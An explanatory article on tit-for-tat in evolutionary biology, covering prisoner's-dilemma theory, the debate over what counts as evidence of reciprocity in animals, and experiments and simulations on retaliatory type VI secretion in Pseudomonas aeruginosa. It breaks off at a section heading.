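# Tit-for-tat in bacteria, other simple organisms and animals, and what it shows about the evolution of cooperation

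## What is tit-for-tat, and what counts as evidence that an organism plays it?

Tit-for-tat is a rule for dealing with a partner one meets repeatedly: cooperate at the first meeting, then do whatever the partner did last time. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which the best choice for one party depends on what another chooses. Biologists adopted the rule because it offers an explanation for why animals, plants and microbes often spend effort helping others, including non-relatives, even though natural selection spreads traits that help their bearers survive and reproduce. If help goes mainly to those who return it, the helper can get back at least as much as it gives up.

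Researchers have since looked for tit-for-tat in organisms including bacteria, yeast, plants, fish, birds and mammals. Whether they have found it depends a lot on what counts as evidence, so both the rule and the standard of proof need to be defined carefully.

### The game and the rule

Tit-for-tat is usually studied in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose either to cooperate or to defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T, the temptation. Two cooperators get R each, the reward, and two defectors get P each, the punishment. A player who cooperates with a defector gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a player the higher payoff whatever the other player does, since T is greater than R and P is greater than S. But if both players defect, they get P each, when they could have had R each by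 cooperating. In biology the payoffs stand for fitness, meaning survival and number of offspring.

A simple version, the donation game, replaces the four payoffs with two numbers. Cooperating costs the actor c and gives the partner b, with b greater than c, and defecting does nothing at all. With b = 3 and c = 1, the player who chooses the row receives:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
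|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = b − c = 2 | S = −c = −1 |
| **Defect** | T = b = 3 | P = 0 |

If the two players never meet again, defection is the only sensible choice. In theory, repeating the game a fixed and known number of times does not help, because both players should defect in the last round, which removes any reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), therefore left the number of rounds open. After each round, the same two players meet again with a continuation probability w. The average number of rounds is then 1/(1 − w), or ten when w = 0.9.

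When tit-for-tat plays a copy of itself, both players cooperate in the first round and then copy each other's cooperation, so each collects 2 in every round. Against always-defect, the rule that never cooperates, it loses 1 in the first round while the defector gains 3. From the second round on it defects too, and both get 0. Against a player that alternates between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection, tit-for-tat copies each move one round late. The alternator therefore receives 3, −1, 3, −1 and averages 1 a round, half of what steady cooperation would have brought. Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner over a whole match, but it does well because pairs of tit-for-tat players do well together.

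### When the rule can hold its ground

An evolutionarily stable strategy is a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can displace by natural selection. The idea goes back to a 1973 article by John Maynard Smith and George Price, and Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, give the formal version. Write W(x′, x) for the fitness of a rare mutant that plays x′ in a population where nearly everyone plays x. The strategy x* is evolutionarily stable if it meets two conditions:

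1. W(x′, x*) ≤ W(x*, x*) for every alternative x′. No mutant does better against the residents than the residents do against one another.
2. Where some mutant does exactly as well, W(x′, x′) < W(x*, x′). Once that mutant becomes common enough to meet its own kind, it does worse against itself than the residents do against it.

Take a population of tit-for-tat players. Each pair earns b − c in the first round, the same in the second if there is a second, and so on:

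(b − c)(1 + w + w² + …) = (b − c)/(1 − w)

A lone always-defect mutant earns b once and nothing afterwards. It fails to invade if

(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which rearranges to w > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for w is one third. At w = 0.9, the residents earn 20 per partnership and the defector earns 3. At w = 0.2, the residents earn only 2.5, so the defector, which still earns 3, can spread. The threshold arises because a player who cooperates with tit-for-tat gives up c now and gains b in the next round, which happens with probability w. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when wb > c.

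Axelrod and Hamilton showed that it is enough to check two of the infinitely many possible mutants, always-defect and an alternator that starts with a defection. Tit-for-tat responds only to the last move, so a mutant that does as well as possible against it must make the same choice every time tit-for-tat is about to make the same move. The only other option is to always cooperate with tit-for-tat, which earns no more than the residents do. The alternator earns (b − wc)/(1 − w²), and comparing this with the residents' payoff gives the same threshold as before, w = c/b. At w = 0.9, the alternator earns about 11, while the residents earn 20.

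Tit-for-tat is not, strictly speaking, evolutionarily stable, although Axelrod and Hamilton concluded that it is when w is large enough. Leimar and McNamara point out that it fails the second condition for stability, because a mutant that always cooperates earns exactly what tit-for-tat earns, both against tit-for-tat and against its own kind. Selection favors neither strategy, so unconditional cooperators can build up by chance, and a defector that appears later can exploit them. The condition w > c/b guarantees only that always-defect cannot invade a population made up of tit-for-tat. A lone tit-for-tat player also cannot invade a population of always-defect, at any value of w, because it gets −1 where the residents get 0. How tit-for-tat gets started is therefore a separate problem.

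### How the idea entered biology

Before tit-for-tat was studied in tournaments and mathematical models, the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed a theory of reciprocity in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971). He argued that unrelated individuals can come to help each other, even when helping puts them at a disadvantage, if the help is likely to be returned later and those who take without giving lose out on further help. He worked through three cases: fish that clean parasites off larger fish, alarm calls in birds, and human beings.

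The animal cases do not fit the theory very well. A grouper that spares its cleaner fish after a cleaning will need it again. A bird whose alarm call spoils a hunt may teach the predator to go elsewhere, which benefits the caller regardless of what its neighbours do. No animal in either case withholds help from a cheat. Leimar and McNamara conclude that Trivers did not claim that reciprocity in the strict sense matters much in species other than humans.

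Axelrod and Hamilton studied cooperation using the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a computer tournament. Axelrod had invited game theorists to submit strategies, and he ran the 14 entries, plus one that moved at random, against each other in games of 200 moves. Some entries used statistical models of the opponent, but tit-for-tat, the simplest, had the highest average score. It won again in a second round with 62 entries, submitted by people who knew the result of the first. Axelrod and Hamilton attributed its success to three properties: it is never the first to defect, it answers a defection at once, and it goes back to cooperating as soon as its partner does. The tournaments made tit-for-tat famous, but they are weak evidence about evolution because people chose the competing strategies, and mutation would not necessarily produce a similar mix.

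The part of their article that matters most for bacteria is an argument that a strategy needs no brain. Axelrod and Hamilton credited bacteria with four capacities, which together are enough for playing a game:

- Bacteria respond strongly to certain features of their surroundings, above all chemical ones.
- Other organisms alter those surroundings, so a bacterium can respond differently according to what its neighbours are doing.
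- A bacterium's descendants can inherit such a conditional response.
- What a bacterium does affects the fitness of the organisms around it, and what they do affects its own.

A strategy in this sense is a heritable link between what happens to an organism and what it does next. It doesn't require understanding, or even individual recognition. Axelrod and Hamilton thought that bacteria could not remember a complicated sequence of past events, and probably could not distinguish between the possible sources of a harmful change. They thought a bacterium might well start making its own toxin when it detected a hostile one, but could not aim that toxin at the offender. *The evolution of tit-for-tat in bacteria via the type VI secretion system* (Smith, Brodmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that at least one species can aim, though, because *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* fires back from the place on its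 surface where a neighbour's weapon struck it.

An organism that cannot tell individuals apart still needs some way to direct its response at the right partner. Axelrod and Hamilton noted that permanent contact makes this possible, as with a hermit crab and the sea anemone on its shell, and so does a fixed meeting place. They also expected the length of an association to matter. One species of hydra, a small freshwater animal, passes its green algae on through its eggs, and the two live together stably. In related species that have to pick up their algae afresh, the algae behave more like an infection. This fits a theory in which cooperation needs a high w (the probability that two partners will meet again), but the comparison covers only a few species, and other differences between them could explain the result. Leimar and McNamara fairly criticise Axelrod and Hamilton's 1981 article for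 discussing many organisms without proposing a decisive test for any of them.

### What a claimed case has to show

Suppose A helps B on Monday and B helps A on Tuesday. Tit-for-tat predicts this, but so do several other explanations, and most of the debate in the field is over how to tell them apart.

First, helping must involve some loss or risk to the helper. If helping benefits the helper immediately, whatever the partner does, there is no temptation to defect and no need for a rule that guards against it. Biologists call this by-product mutualism. For example, an animal that joins a flock to lower its own risk from predators also lowers its neighbours' risk. The helper's loss or risk is hard to measure, though. Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?*, note that most controlled experiments use acts that involve almost no loss or risk,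 or that the animals had to learn through training. The zoologist Tim Clutton-Brock objected in 2009 that no claimed case had shown a net loss of fitness at the time of helping. Carter (2014), in *The Reciprocity Controversy*, answers that such a loss is close to impossible to show, because fitness is measured over a lifetime and, if reciprocity works, the helper does not lose by it over a lifetime. Carter seems right. A measurable short-term loss or risk, such as energy used or exposure to a predator, is about as much as anyone can reasonably ask for.

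The act also has to depend on what the partner did. Equal giving and receiving doesn't show this, because two animals that spend their days together will each give and receive a lot simply by being close. A convincing experiment changes the partner's behaviour, for instance by preventing the partner from helping, keeps everything else the same, and looks for a change in the subject's behaviour. It also needs a comparison with animals that received help from somebody else. Schweinfurth and Call (2019), in *Reciprocity*, distinguish direct reciprocity, helping those who helped you, from generalised reciprocity, helping anyone after receiving help from anyone. Only direct reciprocity resembles tit-for-tat, and the two look alike without that comparison.

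Researchers disagree more about how soon the response should come. Carter objects to testing only for quick, turn-by-turn repayment, because animals with long relationships may tolerate a missed favour much as human friends do. This is a good reason not to conclude that such animals are incapable of reciprocity, but it isn't evidence that they play tit-for-tat, which by definition means copying the partner's last move.

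None of these tests depends on what goes on in the organism's mind. Schweinfurth and Call include a "hard-wired" form of reciprocity, an immediate and fixed response to receiving help, such as that between plants and the fungi that live on their roots. Axelrod and Hamilton made the same argument about bacteria. Some researchers, however, have assumed that reciprocity takes counting, planning and self-restraint, and concluded that hardly any animal is capable of it.

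The help an animal gets back must also be worth more than what it gave up by helping, after allowing for the chance that the help never comes (wb > c). Hardly anyone has measured b, c and w in the wild, and without them it can be unclear which game the animals are playing. Carter gives the example of lions defending a territory, where some lead the charge and others hang back. If intruders win, a resident male may lose all his offspring, so he does better to charge alone than to have nobody charge. In the notation above, S > P, so his game is not a prisoner's dilemma. A female stands to lose only some of her young, so P may well exceed S for her, and she could be playing a different game from the male in the same defence.

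### Rival explanations

Even a costly, conditional act with a good return may have another explanation.

**Kin selection** is the spread of genes for helping because relatives tend to carry the same genes. Hamilton worked out in 1964 that selection favours helping a relative when rb > c, where r is relatedness, one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping a sibling brings 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than c, so selection favours it even if the sibling never does anything in return. Helping a first cousin brings only 0.375, so selection does not favour it. The formula matches wb > c, with relatedness in place of the chance of meeting again. Kinship is a particular concern with bacteria because a cell's neighbours are often copies of it, with r close to 1. A case for reciprocity therefore has to involve non-relatives or show that past help predicts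 present help better than relatedness does.

**Pseudo-reciprocity** means helping another because the recipient's own self-interested behaviour will then benefit the helper. A plant puts resources into fruit, an animal eats the fruit because it is hungry, and the animal spreads the seeds. The animal can't gain by cheating, so the plant doesn't need to guard against it. If a recipient would do no better by withholding the return benefit, no rule like tit-for-tat is at work. This explanation is very hard to rule out. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, a 2025 study of superb starlings, explains that with enough ingenuity one can nearly always think of some by-product, such as a future mate or breeding position, that might have repaid the helper. The study adds that such by-products do not exclude reciprocity, since an animal may benefit from its partner's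 mere survival and still give more to partners that have helped it.

**Partner choice** means favouring or leaving partners according to how they behave, rather than changing one's behaviour towards a fixed partner. Carter describes an experiment on wild vervet monkeys in which one low-ranking female was given the sole ability to open a food store for her group. The grooming she received, relative to what she gave, rose sharply, then fell by about half when a second female was given the same ability. The monkeys had shifted their attention as the supply of useful partners changed, rather than repaying each other move for move. *Reciprocity in group-living animals*, a review, treats partner choice and control of a single partner as two separate routes to balanced exchange, and finds that choice is the more common one in primates. Experiments that allow only one partner can isolate tit-for-tat,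 but they remove an option the animals normally have.

The number of species that qualify depends on how reciprocity is defined. Carter includes partner choice, as Trivers did, and the penalties that plants impose on unhelpful microbes, and so finds good evidence of reciprocity in fungi, plants, fish, birds, rats and primates. Leimar and McNamara reserve the word for a continuing exchange between two individuals in which cheating would bring an immediate benefit and only the withdrawal of help prevents it. They regard the question as unsettled, with opinion moving towards other explanations. As Carter maintains, much of this disagreement is about the meaning of a word. But deciding which organisms play tit-for-tat requires the narrower definition, and an organism that doesn't meet it can still be a thoroughly conditional cooperator.

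### Returning help and returning harm

The discussion so far has been about help, but the evidence from bacteria is mainly about harm, with cells attacking neighbours that attacked them first. This fits the same scheme if we call restraint cooperation and attack defection. Sometimes the choice of label hardly matters. For example, if an animal lets some individuals feed at a carcass it controls and drives off others, we can say that it rewards the first group or that it punishes the second.

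A tit-for-tat player that stops helping avoids the loss c, whereas a bacterium that strikes back against an attacker has to spend energy on its weapon, and may already have been fatally damaged. Withdrawing help makes defection disadvantageous for the partner, so cooperation can continue. Striking back can benefit the cell simply because a dead rival no longer uses up the food. A cell may therefore respond to its neighbour's last move just as a tit-for-tat player would without being in a prisoner's dilemma. Smith and colleagues observe that most theory on reciprocation dealt with cooperation and left out this kind of competition.

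One early exception was Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 article on animal fights, which centred on a strategy they named "retaliator". An animal using this strategy sticks to harmless display until its opponent fights dangerously, and then does the same. The idea seems to have come from Cold War thinking about deterrence, and they used it to explain why animals of the same species so seldom injure each other. Leimar and McNamara, however, conclude that the threat of retaliation matters less in animal contests than the loser's chances of reproducing later. Newly emerged honeybee queens, for example, fight to the death because only one of them can inherit the colony.

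## How does a bacterium detect an attack and strike back?

*Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is the closest known bacterial counterpart to the retaliator, the hypothetical animal in Maynard Smith and Price's article. It lives in soil and water and infects wounds and the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. It usually builds its main antibacterial weapon only after something damages its surface, and it builds the weapon at the damaged spot.

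### The weapon

The type VI secretion system (T6SS) is a spring-loaded molecular needle with which many bacteria inject toxins into cells they touch. About a quarter of Gram-negative species, which have two membranes with a thin wall between them, carry the genes for it. Its parts resemble the tail of a bacteriophage, a virus that lands on a bacterium and drives a tube into it. The T6SS points the other way, from inside the cell outward. Going by the structure that Colautti, Kelly and Whitney (2025), in *Specialized killing across the domains of life*, describe, a single shot runs as follows:

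1. A group of proteins forms a channel through the cell's own two membranes, and a baseplate docks on its inner end.
2. A hollow tube of stacked protein rings grows from the baseplate into the cell, with a sheath around it. The tube ends in a spike with a sharp cone on top. Small toxins ride inside the tube, and larger ones cling to the spike.
3. The sheath contracts and drives the tube, spike and toxins out through the channel and into whatever cell is touching that spot.
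4. The enzyme ClpV takes the contracted sheath apart, and the cell reuses the pieces for another shot.

*Super-Resolution Imaging of Protein Secretion Systems and the Cell Surface* reports that the sheath in *Vibrio cholerae*, the cholera bacterium, takes 20 to 30 seconds to grow by a thousandth of a millimetre, shrinks to about half its length within 5 milliseconds, and comes apart over the next 30 to 60 seconds.

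*P. aeruginosa* has three versions of this weapon, H1, H2 and H3. H1, the main antibacterial one, delivers at least seven toxins. Some cut the victim's cell wall, and another breaks down its DNA. For each toxin, the bacterium also makes an immunity protein that neutralises it. Sister cells carry the same immunity genes, so they normally survive each other's attacks.

Species differ in when and where they fire. Ho (2014), in *Characterization of the Antibacterial Activity of the Type VI Secretion System*, describes *V. cholerae* as constantly building, firing and rebuilding its weapon in different parts of the cell, hitting any neighbour in the way. Biologists usually put the soil bacterium *Acinetobacter baylyi* in the same category. That may be too simple, since Kolesnikov, Berneiser and colleagues (2026), in *Membrane damage induces TagQ/TagR complex-mediated H1-T6SS assembly in Pseudomonas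 aeruginosa*, point out that *Acinetobacter* places up to half of its weapons where it touches another cell. But unlike *P. aeruginosa* with H1, neither species waits for an attack.

### From duels to retaliation

The idea that bacteria retaliate came from watching sister cells. In 2012 the microbiologists Marek Basler and John Mekalanos put a fluorescent label on ClpV, a protein that gathers on contracted sheaths, so that each firing showed up as a bright spot. In *P. aeruginosa* the spots often came in pairs, one on each side of the contact between two neighbouring cells. Basler and Mekalanos called this "T6SS dueling". They suspected that a cell fired back when a neighbour's needle came through its outer membrane. If so, an attack from another species should also make it fire.

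They tested this with Brian Ho, then a graduate student, and published the results in 2013 as *Tit-for-Tat*. The team mixed *P. aeruginosa* on agar with one of two strains of *V. cholerae*, one with a working T6SS and one without. After two hours, the strain with a working T6SS had about 100 times fewer surviving cells than the strain without. When the team used *A. baylyi* instead of *V. cholerae*, the difference was about 1,000-fold. *P. aeruginosa* did little harm to a strain of *Escherichia coli* that has no T6SS, although *V. cholerae* killed the same strain very efficiently.

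In the most telling experiment, researchers put armed and disarmed *V. cholerae*, labelled in different colours, in the same mixture. Damaged cells become round because one of the H1 toxins cuts the wall that keeps them rod-shaped. The team counted an average of 16.8 round armed cells per microscope field, against 0.5 round disarmed ones. Mekalanos told Harvard Medical School that this proved the system was capable of "killing only that cell while causing no collateral damage". The aim was remarkably good, but his claim is slightly overstated, since about one in 35 round cells was disarmed.

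Armed *V. cholerae* might simply have been more fragile, though. Mutants of *P. aeruginosa* settled that. Each lacked one protein from the pathway that controls H1: PpkA, an enzyme that switches assembly on by attaching phosphate to another protein; PppA, which removes the phosphate; or TagT, which the cell needs in order to respond to damage. The figures that Ho gives are average numbers of round *V. cholerae* cells per field:

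| *P. aeruginosa* strain | Armed *V. cholerae* | Disarmed *V. cholerae* |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway intact | 30 | 1.1 |
| Without PpkA | 0.17 | 0 |
| Without PppA | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Without TagT | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Cells without PpkA never fired. Cells without PppA fired more than usual, but repeatedly from one arbitrary spot, whatever their neighbours did. They damaged armed and disarmed cells equally, so armed cells were not more fragile than disarmed ones. When the team used ten *P. aeruginosa* cells for every *V. cholerae* cell, the cells without PppA regained some of their ability to kill, as expected if they fire without aiming and hit only what is in the way. Cells without TagT also kept firing, but no longer coordinated their firing with their neighbours.

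Most of these experiments used *P. aeruginosa* that lacked RetS, a protein that normally limits production of the weapon. LeRoux, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2015), in *Kin cell lysis is a danger signal that activates antibacterial pathways*, objected that removing RetS leaves a broader defence system permanently on and could hide what that system contributes. The criticism is fair, but the aiming does not depend on the mutation, because ordinary *P. aeruginosa* in the three-way mixture produced 9.5 round armed cells per field and 0.15 round disarmed ones.

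### From damage to a new weapon

Kolesnikov and colleagues have worked out most of the steps from a damaged membrane to a new weapon. The process starts with TagQ, a protein on the inner face of the outer membrane. Each cell has about 61,000 copies of TagQ but only about 1,000 of TagR, a protein in the space between the two membranes. Damage causes TagQ and TagR to join in a complex, two of each. This complex seems to bring together two copies of PpkA, a protein in the inner membrane. The paired PpkA attaches phosphate to itself and then to Fha1, a protein inside the cell. Fha1 then promotes the assembly of a baseplate, from which the rest of the weapon grows. Later PppA removes the phosphate from Fha1, and the cell can dismantle the baseplate and build one somewhere else.

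The evidence for the first step is good. Kolesnikov and colleagues treated cells with polymyxin B, an antibiotic that disrupts membranes, then immediately broke the cells open and recovered about six times as much of the TagQ–TagR complex as from untreated cells. Adding the antibiotic after breaking them open made no difference, so the drug was not just making the complex easier to extract. The pairing of PpkA is less certain. It is inferred from finding TagQ, TagR and PpkA bound together and from computer models of how they fit. The role of TagT and its partner TagS is still unclear. They consume ATP, the cell's fuel, and a mutant in which they could not do so stopped duelling, but the team found no sign that they bind to TagQ, TagR or PpkA.

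Colautti and colleagues describe the pathway as firing a weapon that the cell has already assembled, whereas Ho and Kolesnikov both describe it as starting the assembly. The difference matters because a finished weapon that points the wrong way is no use against the attacker. Time-lapse films support the second account, since they show a new sheath forming beside the site of a hit just after it lands.

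The pathway does not always produce retaliation. *Serratia marcescens*, the subject of *Killing with proficiency*, has a similar PpkA pathway but uses its weapon offensively. *V. cholerae* has Fha but no such pathway. The study speculates that Fha was first needed for assembly and only later became a control point. If so, *P. aeruginosa* may have become a retaliator through a fairly small change that linked a damage sensor to an existing assembly step.

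### What counts as an attack

Ho tested whether other kinds of "poking" besides another bacterium's T6SS would trigger a counterattack, and found that conjugation does. In conjugation, one bacterium extends a thin filament, a pilus, to a neighbour and passes it a small ring of DNA, a plasmid. When *E. coli* carried the plasmid RP4, about 96% fewer of its cells survived alongside *P. aeruginosa* than when it did not. Ho then disrupted the plasmid's genes one at a time. *P. aeruginosa* spared *E. coli* that could not build the contact apparatus but still killed those that built it and could not pass on any DNA, so the contact alone was enough. The counterattack also reduced the transfer of a plasmid into *P. aeruginosa* by about 86%.

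The response does not require a neighbouring cell. The number of visible H1 assemblies per cell rose sixfold within 90 seconds of exposure to polymyxin B. Kolesnikov and colleagues list other triggers: chemicals that bind metal ions, loose DNA, and melittin, a component of bee venom. Experiments with the fine tip of an atomic force microscope showed that piercing the outer membrane alone is enough. However, *E. coli* carrying a different plasmid, F, provoked no attack, and Mekalanos's laboratory had little success triggering one with bacteriophages.

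A stab from the needle can provoke retaliation even if it delivers no known toxin. George, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Initiation of H1-T6SS dueling between Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, disabled all four antibacterial toxins in a strain of *V. cholerae* and found that it still provoked *P. aeruginosa* to retaliate. *A. baylyi* without any of its five known toxins did too. An earlier study of a different *V. cholerae* strain had concluded that TseL, a toxic enzyme that breaks down membrane lipids, was both necessary and sufficient to provoke *P. aeruginosa*. TseL may still strengthen the signal in some strains.

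### Who starts a duel between sisters?

If H1 fires only in reply, two sister cells should never begin a duel. George and colleagues suspected that the H2 weapon starts these duels. In their RetS-deficient strain, about 70% of cells assembled H2 whether or not they had neighbours. But over three minutes, 17% of crowded cells assembled H1, compared with 6% of cells that were spread out. Disabling H2 cut the share of cells with active H1 from 15% to about 5%.

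They then mixed cells that had only H2 with cells that had only H1. About half of the cells that used H1 did so right after a neighbour visibly fired H2. Others aimed at H2-armed cells that had not visibly fired, perhaps in reply to a shot from before filming began. So a duel probably starts when one cell's H2 needle hits its sister, the sister replies with H1, and this sets off the first cell's H1. There must be other causes of H1 firing too, because 5% of cells still used H1 after the loss of H2.

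A hit from a sister cell can be harmless. The University of Basel's *Bacteria Supply Their Allies With Munitions* (2016) describes work by Basler's team in which closely related cells reused proteins from the needles that struck them to build their own weapons. But immunity between strains is often incomplete. When George and colleagues deleted the genes for one toxin and its immunity protein from some cells, their relatives' H1 killed many of them. Three to five times as many survived if they also lacked H2, because they provoked fewer counterattacks.

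### Surviving the first hit, and hearing of others' deaths

A cell that strikes only after being attacked has to survive the attack first. In *Mechanisms of Pseudomonas aeruginosa resistance to type VI secretion system attacks*, Tejada-Arranz, Plack and colleagues (2025) disabled the H1 weapon in *P. aeruginosa* and exposed the cells to ten times as many attackers. Without H1, *P. aeruginosa* was more vulnerable to *A. baylyi* but not to *V. cholerae*, and it still survived far better than *E. coli*.

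To find out why, the team turned down the bacterium's genes one at a time and looked for cells that did worse against armed attackers than against disarmed ones. A single regulator, GacA, controls many of the genes they found. Cells without GacA were about 100 times more susceptible than cells that had lost only H1. One protein it controls, MagD, protects against toxins that attack the cell wall, and another, Arc3A, protects against toxins that break down membrane lipids. Unlike immunity proteins, these defences work against toxins from several species. Some of them also make the bacterium more vulnerable to antibiotics.

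GacA is also part of a broader defence system that LeRoux and colleagues studied. They grew ordinary *P. aeruginosa* with *Burkholderia thailandensis*, another species with a T6SS. Its attacks burst some of the *P. aeruginosa* cells, and survivors throughout the population, including those that had not been hit, responded to the remains by making more H1 components. As of 2025, the molecule that triggers this response was still unknown, according to *Bacteria use exogenous peptidoglycan as a danger signal to trigger biofilm formation*.

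Because of the alarm, a higher death rate among armed rivals is not enough to show one-for-one retaliation. LeRoux and colleagues removed the entire pathway from TagQ to PpkA, along with TagF, a repressor that would otherwise have blocked the weapon. These cells could no longer sense where they had been hit, but they still killed armed rivals more efficiently than disarmed ones. The best evidence for such retaliation is the three-way mixture and the films of paired shots, because a general alarm cannot explain why a cell hits one neighbour and spares the next. The alarm is more like generalised reciprocity applied to harm, since an attack by any cell leaves a cell better armed against all others.

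### How close is this to tit-for-tat?

Tit-for-tat requires a record of the partner's last move. In *P. aeruginosa*, that record is phosphate on Fha1 at one place in the cell, which lasts until PppA removes it. Theechoed phosphate doesn't identify the attacker, but this hardly matters in a crowded colony, because the cell next to the damaged spot is usually the one that attacked. Axelrod and Hamilton thought contact could substitute for recognition in this way.

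"Defection" in this system means a breach of the outer membrane. An antibiotic can therefore count as a defector, though it isn't a player in the game, and so can a plasmid donor, which may not be attacking. A rival that eats all the food without piercing its neighbours doesn't count. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating, and the bacterium fits that rule only if we look at H1 alone, which it mostly doesn't build until something damages the cell. But the same cell may be firing H2 at its neighbours unprovoked, which is hard to call cooperation.

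Even so, the reflex is a strategy in Axelrod and Hamilton's sense. It looks deliberate because the damage usually comes from a neighbour and the bacterium strikes back at the place where it was hit. The experiments also show that *P. aeruginosa* leaves harmless neighbours alone. Ho suggests that it might "prefer to coexist and cooperate" with them, but the experiments do not show this. It could hold back because it gains from their company or because nothing has triggered the weapon.

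## Does one-for-one retaliation pay for bacteria?

*P. aeruginosa* fires only after it has been hit, so it is injured before it fights back. This raises the question of how natural selection could have favoured retaliation. Smith and colleagues simulated fights between bacteria with different firing rules. Cells that answered each hit with one shot, the closest match to tit-for-tat, usually lost to cells that fired constantly in random directions. Cells that answered each hit with two shots won, as long as they could survive the first hit.

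### The simulated fights

The simulation is an agent-based model, meaning that it tracks every cell separately. Rod-shaped cells grow, divide and push one another around on a flat patch with a fixed stock of food, and the contest ends when the food runs out. Two strains start in equal numbers at random positions, with 10, 50 or 200 cells each. Each strain follows one of four strategies:

- Unarmed cells have no weapon.
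- Random attackers fire all the time from random points on their surface, at a rate that can evolve.
- One-for-one retaliators fire once for each hit they take, from the spot where it landed.
- Two-for-one retaliators fire twice for each hit, also from that spot.

Cells of the same strain are immune to each other's toxins. A cell of another strain starts to die after a certain number of hits (two in most of the simulations). A dying cell stops growing and eating, which leaves more food for the survivors.

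Weapons slow growth in the model, according to this formula:

growth rate = maximum rate × (1 − 0.05 − 0.001 × shots per hour)

In Smith and colleagues' model, carrying the weapon reduces a cell's growth rate by 5%, and firing it 50 times an hour reduces it by another 5%. A cell eats at the same rate for its size however fast it grows, so an armed cell also produces fewer offspring from the same amount of food. Nobody had measured these effects directly, so Smith and colleagues chose values that gave random attackers an ideal firing rate close to that of real *V. cholerae* and *A. baylyi*, about 50 to 100 shots per hour. They then repeated the contests with many other values.

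### When a rare strategy spreads

Winning a fight does not guarantee that a strategy will spread. Fighting may leave the winning strain with few cells, while peaceful strains on other patches produce many that go on to settle new patches. Smith and colleagues therefore used two tests. They measured a strain's fitness as the natural logarithm of the factor by which its total volume grew during a contest. F(A, B) is the fitness of strategy A on a patch it shares with strategy B.

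1. In the local test, a rare strategy A spreads if F(A, B) > F(B, A). It only has to outgrow the strain beside it.
2. In the global test, A spreads if F(A, B) > F(B, B). Most patches hold only B when A is rare, so A has to do better than B does against its own kind. To replace B for good, A must also satisfy F(A, A) ≥ F(B, A) once it is common.

Suppose that an armed strain grows eightfold on a shared patch while its unarmed rival grows fourfold. Their fitnesses are 2.08 and 1.39, so the armed strain passes the local test. But if unarmed strains grow sixteenfold when they have a patch to themselves, their fitness there is 2.77, and the armed strain fails the global test.

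In the simulations the two tests mostly agreed. At the highest starting density, random attackers could invade an unarmed population at any firing rate above zero. At lower densities they could invade only at a narrower range of rates, which was generally narrower still in the global test. Density matters because the weapon works only on contact. Borenstein, Ringel and colleagues pointed out in *Established Microbial Colonies Can Survive Type VI Secretion Assault* (2015) that killing happens only along the border between two strains, while growth happens everywhere. In their experiments, unarmed *E. coli* could survive alongside armed *V. cholerae*, and even dominate, if the *E. coli* had time to form small colonies first.

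Once random attackers are common, they mostly fight each other. A strain that fires a little faster can then invade a slower one, until the burden of the extra shots outweighs their benefit. The firing rate settles at a level where no faster or slower mutant can outcompete the strain. This level is lower under global competition, where a strain that puts a lot of resources into fighting its neighbour loses out to strains elsewhere that grow more.

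### Why one-for-one retaliation loses

A one-for-one retaliator does badly against both unarmed cells and random attackers. Unarmed cells never provoke it, so it never fires at them, and they outgrow it because carrying the weapon slows its growth. At high starting densities, random attackers can invade and take over a population of one-for-one retaliators even with a fairly low firing rate, in both the local and the global test.

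The result in the global test is surprising if we think of the prisoner's dilemma. Two retaliator strains share a patch in peace because neither strikes first, so their only burden is the 5% for carrying weapons. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this sort of peace protects tit-for-tat from defectors. The bacterial result is different probably because an attacker can end the match by killing its neighbour. The dead neighbour cannot hit back, and the attacker's strain gets the food it would have eaten.

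Smith and colleagues call the attacker's edge a first-strike advantage. A small duel shows how it works. Put one random attacker next to one retaliator, let two hits kill either of them, and count only the shots that land:

| Event | Hits on the retaliator | Hits on the attacker, one-for-one | Hits on the attacker, two-for-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker lands a shot | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The retaliator replies | 1 | 1 | 2, and it dies |
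| The attacker lands another shot | 2, and the retaliator dies | 1 | no second shot |

A cell that retaliates one-for-one is always one hit behind its attacker. Making both cells tougher does not help. If it takes ten hits to kill a cell, the retaliator has landed only nine when it receives its tenth. At best, it fires a last shot while dying and kills the attacker too.

More generally, let a cell die after N hits, and let the retaliator return m shots for each hit. By the time it has taken N − 1 hits and replied to all of them, it has landed m(N − 1) shots. It wins the duel if

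m(N − 1) ≥ N.

This is never true when m = 1. When m = 2, it is true whenever N is at least 2. When N = 1, it is false for every m, because the first hit kills the retaliator before it can hit back.

The duel leaves out details such as missed shots, growth and other neighbours, but the full simulation gave the same pattern. Two-for-one retaliators beat random attackers at every firing rate and starting density that Smith and colleagues tried. High density, which had helped the attackers against one-for-one retaliators, now helped the two-for-one retaliators. When a single hit killed, two-for-one did no better than one-for-one because the second shot brought no benefit.

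Experiments on a different species suggest that striking early matters in real bacteria too. Lin, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *A subcellular biochemical model for T6SS dynamics reveals winning competitive strategies*, studied two strains of *Vibrio fischeri*, a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. Each strain can kill the other, and both build their weapons only after moving from liquid to a surface. When the team mixed the strains on agar straight from liquid, the strain that built its weapons faster covered 99.3% of the area after 24 hours. When both strains had first spent six hours on agar, and so were already armed when mixed, they covered 46.6% and 53.4%. The split was also almost even when the team disabled the weapon in both strains.

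Once armed, the two strains also killed unarmed cells at about the same rate, so the early start seems to explain the lopsided result. But neither strain retaliates, and the experiment compared populations that armed at different speeds, so it doesn't measure how much a single cell loses by being hit first.

### Aim matters more than saving energy

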